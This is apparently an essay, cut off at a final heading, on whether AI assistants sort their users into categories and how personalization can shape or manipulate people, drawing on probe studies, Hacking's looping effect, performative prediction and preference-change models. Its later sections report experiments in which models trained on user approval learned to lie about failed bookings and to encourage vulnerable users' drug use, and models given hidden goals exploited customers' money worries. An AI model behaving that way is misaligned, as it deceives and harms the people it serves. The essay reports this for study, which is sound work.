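An assistant could have all of these features and use what it learns against Ana. Her employer supplies the assistant and may have instructed it to fill extra shifts. The more closely it attends to her, the better it will know when she finds it hardest to say no. A commenter made the general point to Sahil that a hostile superintelligence might use extreme sensitivity to context to pursue its own goals.

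Sahil agrees that this would be dangerous, and says that a personalized torture chamber would probably be a lot worse than a standard one. He replies that he uses "sensitivity" as we do when we call a friend sensitive. Being sensitive to something in this sense means finding it meaningful in a way that prompts a caring response, so someone moved only by their own goals is insensitive to yours. Demski uses "indifference" in a similarly broad way, so that even someone who hates you counts as indifferent if your preferences don't move them as you would wish.

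This settles what the word means but doesn't solve the engineering problem. A system can understand exactly what Ana's promise means to her and still try to get her to break it. Sahil accepts that giving existing machinery more local information doesn't make it care. His argument about falling costs therefore explains how a system might come to notice particulars, but not why it would use them for the person's benefit. Whether a language model does so depends on what developers trained it to do and on the instructions in its context, many of which Ana may never see.

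The definition is also hard to apply. Sahil says perhaps no single formal definition covers everything he means by sensitivity, and he hopes future AI will make a "live definition" usable. Groundless counts unfairness, lack of freedom and even death as failures of sensitivity. With a term this broad, almost anything bad a system does counts as insensitivity, so it is hard to say what the theory rules out. Sahil can fairly reply that people recognize harm and deception without agreeing on how to define them. Developers can also measure some of what he cares about without defining it, such as how many times Ana has to make the same correction.

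### Accountability needs records

Another reader of Demski's explainer worried that custom-made software would make it harder to trace how anything came about. The same is true of custom-made descriptions of people. Suppose the assistant recommended on Tuesday that a project go to Dev instead of Ana because it interpreted her as overworked, and that this interpretation lapsed on Thursday. If Ana complains on Friday, the basis for the recommendation may no longer be available to examine.

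The obvious solution is to log what the assistant did, the evidence it used and the interpretation it relied on, and to keep that log out of the context for later decisions. Ana could then challenge Tuesday's decision without Tuesday's guess affecting next month's work. But the log is itself a stored record about her, so anyone who insists on keeping no profile has to give up this kind of accountability. The log may also mislead, because, as Sahil warns, a model's written chain of thought can rationalize an answer it was already going to give.

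Some complaints require categories as well as records. If Ana suspects that the assistant gives fewer projects to people it infers are religious, an auditor has to find out whom it put in that group and compare them with everyone else. Descriptions in Ana's and Ben's own words would not allow that comparison. Levinas made a similar point in *Otherwise than Being* (1974), where he argued that once there is a third person to consider, justice requires us to compare people whom we would otherwise treat as incomparable. An employer could keep fixed categories out of the assistant's daily decisions, but would still need them for audits.

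### Demski's doubt and the missing experiments

Live theory is also a plan for a period when AI can adapt to individuals but doesn't yet pursue its own aims against them. Demski says the vision makes sense only if the dangers from autonomous AI are mild or come later. Sahil expects them to come later, because he thinks competent self-preservation depends on a close connection between a mind and its body. If someone simulated your brain on a computer, the simulated you would try to regulate its simulated temperature but would do nothing to stop the processor from overheating. He predicts that for some time AI systems will resemble people who can't feel pain, who he says know they should look after themselves but lack the motivation.

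Demski doubts this part most. He thinks a simulated person who learned about the processor could redirect their concern with little work, and he sees no argument yet that skilled self-preservation should take AI especially long to develop. He also questions the comparison with pain. People who can't feel it may get hurt because they don't know something is wrong, not because they don't care.

If Demski is right, developers can't count on having time to fit AI into networks of care gradually, and need another reason to trust its motives from the start. His doubt has less bearing on whether systems must impose categories, because an assistant can keep Ana's own descriptions, let its guesses expire and ask before it acts, whatever is true about self-preservation. Demski sees value in soloware even without the rest of Sahil's forecast.

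Groundless lists articles, a poster, recorded talks and prototype demonstrations on its *Research* page, but no experiment that tests the position. About 20 people at the 2025 AI Safety Camp produced eight prototype interfaces, and three teams then presented further prototypes, including one for a soloware platform. The prototypes could show that people can build such tools, but not that the tools describe their users more justly than a fixed scheme would.

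Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by recruiting people who, like Ana, have an unusual reason for a regular habit. Some would get an assistant with fixed scales, some an assistant with a written profile they can edit, and some an assistant that also lets its guesses expire and looks for cases that fit no description. Each person would explain the habit once. The researchers would then count how often each assistant repeats the mistake in situations the explanation didn't mention, how often it applies the explanation where it doesn't belong, and how many questions it asks.

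## Whether language models sort their users without being told to

The four positions differ first on whether a system will sort people even when nobody designs it to. Some sorting is deliberate, as when OpenAI has ChatGPT estimate whether a user is under 18. But nobody gives a language model a list of the kinds of people who will use it. If it nonetheless treats Ana as religious after a few remarks about her Friday evenings, choosing better scales, profiles or norms won't be enough to prevent that.

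### What a linear probe measures

As a language model reads a conversation, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to recover some fact about the user from them. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function, which also appears in the Bradley-Terry formula:

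P(user belongs to the group) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)))

The x's are the activations. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to conversations whose users they have already labeled. For example, if there are three activations (0.5, −1 and 2), their weights are 1, 0.5 and 1, and b is 0, then the total is 2 and the probability is about 0.88.

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. The spelling in Ana's emails might reveal where she went to school without affecting how a colleague answers them. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers alter the activations and see whether its answers change.

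A probe also can't discover kinds of people, because researchers choose the groups beforehand. If they divide age into four brackets, the probe puts every user in one of them, even if the model represents age as a continuous scale.

### TalkTuner

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) present TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that displays what probes detect about the user. They built it on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that newer ones have since surpassed. They had two language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a particular age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained probes on the model's activations at that point. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations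 held back from training.

The researchers then used the weights of a second set of probes to alter the activations while the model answered questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Another language model compared the answers under opposite settings, such as male and female, and matched them to the right setting for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some effects were not obvious. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

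Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Nearly half noticed biased answers. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one when he set his status towards low. The dashboard had also classed him as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses. Three participants got more detailed answers when the chatbot treated them as men, and one woman was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Seven participants worried about privacy, and five found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred. Even so, participants wanted to see the user model and to be able to change it, rating each wish at about 6 out of 7.

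After six turns of conversation, 78% of the dashboard's guesses about the participants' ages, genders and levels of education were correct. Always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have done better, with at least 82% correct, because all 19 participants had been to college, nearly all fell into the "adult" bracket, and 11 were women.

The probe accuracies have a similar weakness. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier only on short strings of words and letters from the same conversations, without a language model. The table compares this classifier with the probes and also shows how often the altered answers matched the intended setting.

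| Attribute | Probe on activations | Classifier on wording alone | Altered answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 97% |

The imaginary users had practically stated their attributes in the conversation, so, as Garg points out, the accuracies don't settle whether the model represents its users. The altered answers are better evidence because they show that these activations can affect what the model writes, though not how far an ordinary conversation would shift the activations.

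### Stereotypes against stated identities

TalkTuner's training conversations mixed a user's identity with stereotypes about it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated the two by building 14,000 conversations from templates. Some users began by stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and others did not. In six further rounds, each user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of these were neutral, such as bread or watching movies, and others were stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian users or beer with men.

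This gave four types of conversation: no stated identity with neutral topics, no stated identity with stereotyped topics, a stated identity with neutral topics, and a stated identity with stereotypes of a different group. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) after the introduction and again after one, three and six more rounds. They used probes trained only on the introductions, with "no information" as a possible result, and checked which group the model assigned the highest probability when completing a sentence about the user. They also asked the models direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and made indirect requests, such as for a story about a festival from the user's culture.

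The models mostly retained a user's stated identity when the topics were neutral. Llama's probes stayed above 90% accuracy for all attributes, while OLMo's fell to 67% for age by the end. When users didn't state an identity, stereotypes strongly affected some models. Gemma's probe classed users as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Asian stereotypes and in 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time when asked directly, so a user who asked "What is my race?" would rarely have discovered this. But when asked for the festival story, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

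When users stated their identity, the effect shrank but did not always disappear. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the stereotypes contradicted the user's stated gender. Gemma did worse, with its probe picking the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for nonbinary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Gemma's indirect answers also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

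As a remedy, Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards the group the user had stated, by adding a multiple of a probe's weights. The stated group became the most likely ending in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. If they pushed too hard, the answer consisted only of the group's name. When the user hadn't stated a group, they pushed towards "no information" instead, but the indirect answers then generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The remedy therefore mostly helps people who have already told the model who they are.

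### From readable to used

More recent work suggests that probes trained on stated identities don't transfer well to normal conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such probes for three models. The probes scored about 0.98 out of 1 when users gave explicit cues but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

Their own method starts from the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, given after it reads a conversation. The method then compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers that lead a copy of the model without access to the conversation to give the same answers. Probes trained this way scored between 0.66 and 0.72 on natural conversations. With Llama 3.1 8B, changing the 128 numbers to target one attribute changed the model's answer about that attribute 78% of the time,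 compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. However, it also changed the answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time. This suggests that the model doesn't store the attributes separately, so a mistake about someone's income might also affect its inferences about their education.

Holmov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because a model may hedge or give an unlisted value when it answers freely. But the researchers then supplied the categories themselves. The model's answers show which categories it favors, not that it would have sorted users that way without being asked.

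In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked five models to recommend five films in pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user dropped hints associated with a race, gender or age. Hints associated with Black people or with children changed the recommendations in all five models, while hints associated with white people changed them in none. In the clearest cases, the more a hint changed the model's internal activations, the more it changed the recommendations, with correlations as high as 0.87.

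To test whether the models used this signal, they subtracted it from the activations. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the share of films associated with the hinted race by up to 13 percentage points, while subtracting a random signal did almost nothing. The 13-point drop came at the strongest setting, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as large rather than just deleting it. Weaker settings had smaller effects.

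This is good evidence that the models use the signal, but they may do so without inferring anything about the user. Someone who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration might get films about Black families because the model stays on the topic. Yan and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish this from the model using a more abstract representation of the person's race.

### Real conversations

Tests on real conversations give the sorting claim much less support. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law or politics to conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment, then put them to three models, including Qwen3.6 27B. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $340 and never exceeded $900, while the gap between individual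 conversations could reach $20,000. On yes-or-no questions, at most 2 answers in 50 differed between the most distinct groups.

The models were also poor at identifying the groups. Kimi K2.6, a much more capable model, had to infer seven attributes of PRISM users. For only two of them, gender and English proficiency, did it do better than always guessing the most common group. Probes on two smaller models did only slightly better than guessing.

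The topic of the conversation had the largest effect on Llama's salary recommendations. It recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about looking for a job. If Ana asked for help with an application and then asked what salary to request, she might get a lower figure than a colleague who had been planning a cruise. Llama would then be treating her as a job seeker, a category in the broad sense, though few people would think to look for it in an audit. Younger people talk more about job searches, which helps explain why they get slightly lower salary recommendations. A model can therefore treat age groups differently without representing anyone's age.

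A single conversation may contain too little information. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* reports a 2026 audit that gave Llama-3.3-70B people's longer chat histories and asked it to infer their traits. The model did well on country of residence, scoring 0.86 out of 1. But its explanations relied heavily on four stereotypes, including that technical topics indicate a man and that modern interests indicate a young person. It classed half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone over 45. Because the researchers asked for these inferences, the audit does not show how often a model sorts people unprompted.

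All the studies that looked inside models used open ones, because researchers need access to the activations, and none of these models had more than 14 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may be better at recognizing either individuals or groups.

### Assistants that remember

Current assistants also keep user models in plain text. According to *PersistBench* (2026), prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that these systems usually start a conversation with a fixed set of memories about the user in the context. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such memories from ChatGPT users who donated their data. Judging by a keyword search, users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure when making major career decisions.

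But 84% of the memories were based directly on what users had told the chatbot. This fits the second position better than the first, since most memories record something about one person instead of assigning that person to a group. Users can also read, edit and delete the memories.

Stored memories affect what an assistant does. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an outsider can work out what an agent has retained about its user from the agent's choices. Memory can also carry a bias from one subject to another. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 exchanges with six models and inserted prejudiced remarks about various groups into the requests. The models' decisions about other people became more biased over time, including in areas unrelated to the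 remarks. However, the researchers had planted the prejudice, and the decisions weren't about the user. An assistant might similarly carry a guess about Ana's Fridays over to her holidays, but the simulation didn't test that.

There is little evidence on how months of such inferences affect users. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over time, but it instructed its models to use only what participants had stated about themselves and left the effects of inferred attributes to future work.

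### Learned from text or produced by learning

Language models thus link people to groups that nobody listed for them, at least when the conversation contains strong cues. This doesn't show that every learner would. Many documents associate miso soup with Japan and beer with men, and a model that learns to predict this text will learn those associations, even if sorting people were of no use for learning about them.

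An experiment could separate these explanations by training small models from scratch on text about an invented population. Its members would vary smoothly in how late they like to work, on a scale from 0 to 1, with no natural groups. Some models would train on text that describes only what each person does. Others would train on text that describes the same behavior but calls everyone above 0.5 an "owl" and everyone below it a "lark", and includes generalizations about both. Researchers would then give each model new users, described only by what they do, and test whether it treats people at 0.45 and 0.55 more differently than people at 0.55 and 0.65.

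If the model trained on "owls" and "larks" treats the two users in the first pair much more differently than the two in the second, while the model that never saw a group name changes its treatment smoothly along the whole scale, the kinds came from the text. If the model that never saw a group name also makes sudden jumps somewhere on the scale, learning itself produces kinds. Testing a third population whose members do form two clusters would show whether the test can detect kinds at all. Researchers would also need a classifier that uses only wording, as in Garg's study, to check that the new users' descriptions don't reveal their groups.

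Theorems on learning imply that even a model without jumps would need some assumption about which people are alike. Such a model would show only that a learner can learn without putting people into categories, but commercial assistants learn from text that is full of those categories.

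## Whether a category changes the person, and when that is manipulation

The four positions also differ on whether a model can describe someone without changing them. A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but if Ana's assistant treats her as burned out, she may come to see herself that way, and anyone who checked the description afterwards would find it accurate.

### Hacking's looping effect

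Ian Hacking spent more than twenty years studying how classifications affect the people they describe. In *Kinds of People* (2006), a lecture to the British Academy, he calls these people moving targets because experts' investigations change them, and the experts then have to revise their descriptions.

One of Hacking's cases is multiple personality. Around 1970, after a few sensational cases, some psychiatrists began to diagnose it. At first their patients had the expected symptoms, including two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added this to the standard symptoms, and therapists tried to draw out more personalities. They also settled on sexual abuse in early childhood as the cause, and patients then recovered memories of it. In 1986 Hacking wrote that people with multiple personalities could never have their own bars, as gay people do, but he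 visited such a bar in 1991.

Hacking insists that names don't change people by themselves. He lists five elements that interact: the classification, the people, institutions such as clinics and conferences, the beliefs experts and the public hold, and the experts. A guess in the memory of Ana's assistant involves few of these elements, so we might expect it to change her less than a diagnosis would. But an assistant that millions of people consult can act as the expert and also spread the beliefs.

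People also resist the categories others put them in. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, Hacking describes how gay people took back control of a classification that doctors had made medical, and how some autistic people want others to stop trying to make them normal. Unlike the members of an unnamed cluster, both groups knew what others called them and could find one another.

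Critics have attacked the theory around the looping effect more than the effect itself. Hacking once treated "human kinds" as a special class because of this effect. The philosopher Rachel Cooper disputes his argument in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds* (2004). By 2006 Hacking had rejected the idea of such a class himself. Other critics argue that some kinds of people are stable.

Hacking's essay mentions a rival view that matters more for Ana, which is that treatments change people but ideas don't. If so, the lighter workload would change her but the words "burned out" would not, and the assistant could safely show her its guess as long as it didn't act on it. If ideas do change people, showing her the guess would itself be risky. To find out, researchers would have to treat everyone alike and vary only what people believe about how others see them.

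### Advertisements that imply a label

*An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) did roughly this in four studies of online advertising. In one, described in Ohio State University's press release *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 college students spent ten minutes on the internet and then saw an advertisement for an invented restaurant with "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement matched their browsing, told others that it matched details such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

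All the students saw the same advertisement. Those who thought it matched their browsing were more likely than the others to say it suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food, and to say they would buy a discount coupon. Students who thought it matched their age and gender were no more interested in the coupon than those who had no explanation.

In another experiment, people who saw an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product, and thought it reflected their behavior, came to see themselves as greener and were then more likely than others to donate to an environmental cause. But advertisements for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. Summers and colleagues conclude that a label affects people only if it plausibly connects to what they have already done.

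The restaurant experiment varied only the explanation, so its result counts against the view that only treatments change people. But the shift was towards a flattering label, and the researchers measured it within minutes. The experiment doesn't show that Ana would come to think of herself as burned out, or that she would still think so a month later.

The closest thing to a replication is a master's thesis, *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020), which tested unflattering advertisements as well as flattering ones. Petro assigned 120 people to five groups, with only about 24 in each, to see personalized advertisements, non-personalized ones, or none. She found some support for the idea that unflattering personalized advertisements temporarily change how people see themselves, but not for her hypothesis that they do so by making people feel observed. Summers and colleagues, in a passage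 that the trade magazine B&T quotes, point to earlier research in which negative labels had minimal impact. It is therefore unsettled whether an unflattering label such as "burned out" affects people as much as "sophisticated" does.

Petro also describes interviews by Eslami and colleagues (2018) with people who saw which interests an advertising system had attributed to them. When the system was wrong, many of them looked for reasons it might be right. If Ana does this, she will probably find some, because almost anyone can remember a few exhausting weeks. A label that seemed implausible can become plausible as she searches her memory.

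Nobody appears to have repeated the restaurant experiment with a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of people who used AI to reframe negative thoughts about themselves. When the AI's account only partly resembled them, they saw it as "another self" who was more positive or capable. They could aspire to be this self but might also find it alienating. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) argues that chatbots can influence how people tell their own stories. If someone describes a bad day at work and a chatbot tells her she was brave, she may adopt an interpretation she wouldn't have reached alone. Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can state such a label outright and repeat it for months. *The silent accumulation* hypothesizes that long exposure to personalization could make people less able to explore who they are.

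### Why a better model may have more influence

These experiments are a problem for the second position, which recommends replacing crude groups with accurate individual descriptions. Targeting by behavior affected the students, but targeting by age and gender did not, presumably because they learned nothing about themselves from it.

A calculation shows why this might be so even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that she is burned out. She believes that the assistant applies this label to 80% of people who are burned out and 20% of those who aren't. When she learns that it has applied the label to her, her odds become

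(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.7

which is a probability of about 63%. If she believes the figures are 95% and 5%, her probability rises to about 89%. If she thinks the assistant went only by her age and gender, and that these have nothing to do with burnout, it stays at 30%. Ana isn't in fact burned out, so the more reliable she thinks the assistant is, the further its mistake leads her astray.

A more reliable assistant makes fewer mistakes, which partly makes up for this. An accurate label also doesn't always have much effect. Telling Ana that she likes short replies changes little if she already knew. A label influences her most when she finds it believable but hadn't already accepted it. Summers and colleagues compared plausible labels with implausible ones, not good models with excellent ones, so the claim that influence grows with accuracy is an inference from their results.

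Accuracy may matter less than a reputation for it. Every student in the restaurant experiment saw the same advertisement, so it reflected nothing specific to any of them. It worked because they believed it reflected something about them. If an assistant has been right about Ana nine times, she will give its tenth claim the same authority, even though that claim is a guess.

### Predictions that change what they predict

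A model can change someone by labeling her or by changing which options she sees. Economists have long worried about forecasts that alter what they forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. They also give examples from digital platforms. A site that predicts you will like a video displays it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. When a service predicts light traffic on a road, it sends drivers there, which makes the prediction false.

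The usual measure of a predictive model is its risk, meaning its expected error on some distribution of data. Write this as Risk(θ, D), where θ is the model and D the distribution. If using the model changes how people behave, the data depend on the model, and D becomes D(θ). The performative risk is the model's error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Now suppose a model φ is in use and its developers replace it with θ. We can split the new model's performative risk into two parts:

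PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The part before the brackets is the new model's error on people as they behave now, and reducing it is learning. The part in brackets is how much the error changes as a result of changing people's behavior. Making that part negative is steering, because it reduces the error by changing how people behave.

Suppose Ana's assistant predicts whether she will pick assignment A, which is routine, or assignment B, which involves clients. She picks A 60% of the time, so the best guess is always A, and it is wrong 40% of the time. The developers now have the assistant put A at the top of her list, and she starts picking it 90% of the time. The guess is the same as before, but it is wrong only 10% of the time:

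PR(θ) = 0.4 + (0.1 − 0.4) = 0.1

The whole improvement comes from steering. The assistant knows no more about who Ana was before the change.

The assistant could have improved by learning instead. Suppose that Ana is short of sleep in half her weeks, and that she picks A 90% of the time in those weeks and 30% of the time in the others. She still picks A 60% of the time overall. An assistant that discovers the pattern will guess A in the bad weeks and B in the others. It will be wrong 10% of the time in the bad weeks and 30% in the others, or 20% on average. This halves the error from 40% without changing her. But steering reduced it to 10%, so a developer who looks only at the error rate would choose to steer.

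An assistant can steer someone without anyone intending it to. Suppose the assistant estimates the probability p that Ana picks A and moves A further up her list the higher p is, and that she then picks A with probability 0.45 + 0.5p. The assistant starts with an accurate estimate of 0.6, but using that estimate raises her rate to 0.75. When the developers retrain it on the new data, its estimate becomes 0.75 and her rate rises to about 0.83, then to about 0.86 in the next round. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.9, where the prediction matches her behavior.

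Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a point performatively stable, because the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the model. They also restate a theorem on when repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. It does so if

εβ / γ < 1

where ε measures how strongly people's behavior responds to the model, β how strongly the slope of the error responds to the data, and γ how sharply the error curves as the model changes. With squared error β and γ are equal, so Ana's response of 0.5 meets the condition. If people respond too strongly, retraining may never settle.

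The looping effect has a similar structure, but in Hacking's cases the categories also change. Psychiatrists changed what counted as multiple personality, whereas in this example Ana's behavior and the estimate change while options A and B stay the same.

We also cannot use the formula to judge whether steering is bad for Ana, because it measures only errors and has no term for her interests. She may enjoy routine work more than she expected and be glad that the assistant drew her attention to it. To decide whether the change is welcome, we need to know whether to go by Ana's opinion before the change or after it.

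### Which preferences count when preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal way to ask this. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which a system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the results. In their dynamic-reward version, the person also has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

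T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the state of the world and a is the action. The same event can therefore be good by a person's standards on Monday and bad by her standards on Friday.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He never wants to see them now, but he would always want to if he became one. Suppose the system tries to maximize his total reward, as he judges it at each moment. Showing him the first conspiracy theory lowers the total by 100, but every later one adds 100, because by then he likes them. From the third step on, converting him gives a higher total than not converting him.

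Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximize. They differ in whose judgment counts.

| Definition | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence succeeds if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and can still change the person |
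| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't improve on that course, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Still favors clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
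| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Often permits only inaction |

A system that serves someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. Having the system look only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because clickbait pleases people immediately and disappoints them later.

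The last definition in the table, ParetoUD, comes from Carroll and colleagues themselves. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person expects to do at least as well with it as with a system that does nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ, and π_noop is the policy of inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that can't be improved for some version of the person without making it worse for another. Converting Bob fails because his present self objects. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, withdrawing the conspiracies might fail because he would object to losing them.

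For an office assistant, the rule may be less restrictive than it sounds. Sorting Ana's messages probably helps her whether or not she comes to see herself as burned out. Giving her lighter work helps only if she comes to see herself that way, so the rule forbids it. But one future version of Ana who objects is enough to block a policy. If she might come to resent all automated help, the rule forbids even the sorting. Someone therefore has to decide which future versions of her to include, and that choice largely determines what the assistant may do.

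The analysis assumes that the system knows every reward function a person could have and how its actions would change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose Bob dislikes opera until he has heard a lot of it. The numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, but most of us would be less troubled. So no formula that uses only these numbers can separate manipulation from education, because we also have to know how the change came about.

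### Models trained on users' approval

The conspiracy example is hypothetical, but language models do learn to influence people if their training rewards it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then used it to generate new ones.

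In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted this, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use and gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The model's behavior in this setting was almost entirely unproblematic at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them.

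Few real people would reward a therapist for harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two types. "Gameable" users had backgrounds implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The others were independent and did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It had to tell the two types apart to win approval from both, because treating everyone the same way would have lost the approval of one of them.

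The finding also held when the descriptions didn't say that the gameable users were gullible. So training on approval can teach a model to sort people even when nobody asks it to. But the researchers had built a population with two distinct types, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would invent types where people differ only in degree.

The harm is hard to find when the model targets only a few users. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen therapy conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none with a gameable user.

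Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behavior, with limited success. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned a subtler tactic, talking users out of their trips. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good.

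No real people took part, and simulated users are poor substitutes in some respects. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users become sycophantic as soon as they reply to a model, while real users do so only gently. In real conversations, users and models make each other more sycophantic, whereas in simulations the model becomes less sycophantic as the user becomes more agreeable. These differences matter less for the therapy conversations, which had only one turn. It matters more whether some real users would reward harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues think a small minority plausibly would, which is enough for their result.

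Some unwelcome personalization is untargeted. According to *OP-Bench* (2026), giving assistants a memory of their users makes them more deferential and agreeable towards people of every background tested. This suggests that the memory itself causes the change, rather than particular traits of the users.

### Hidden goals and disclosed weaknesses

Companies can also give an assistant a reason to exploit people without training it further. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations, each with two options. They first recorded which option a model recommended without a goal, then told it to get the customer to choose the other one. In one situation, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials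 without a goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are".

Ordinary salesmanship could explain some of this, so Jiang and colleagues paired each customer who disclosed a weakness with one who said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They then measured how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. The targeting effect is

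(rate with goal − rate without, vulnerable) − (rate with goal − rate without, control)

If a goal raised this rate from 5% to 25% for customers short of money and from 5% to 15% for the others, the effect would be 10 percentage points.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or shortage of money to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted it in at most 2.1% of replies. Across the nine open models, the targeting effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 for anxious ones. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. Customers who said they knew little about the subject faced less exploitation than those who claimed to know a lot, so the models didn't target every apparent weakness.

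The customers in this experiment were written messages, so it doesn't show whether the tactics work on real people. Jiang and colleagues cite another experiment, by Sabour and colleagues (2026), that suggests such advisers can be effective. When people consulted an AI adviser with a hidden objective, their odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the adviser as helpful.

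### A test for manipulation

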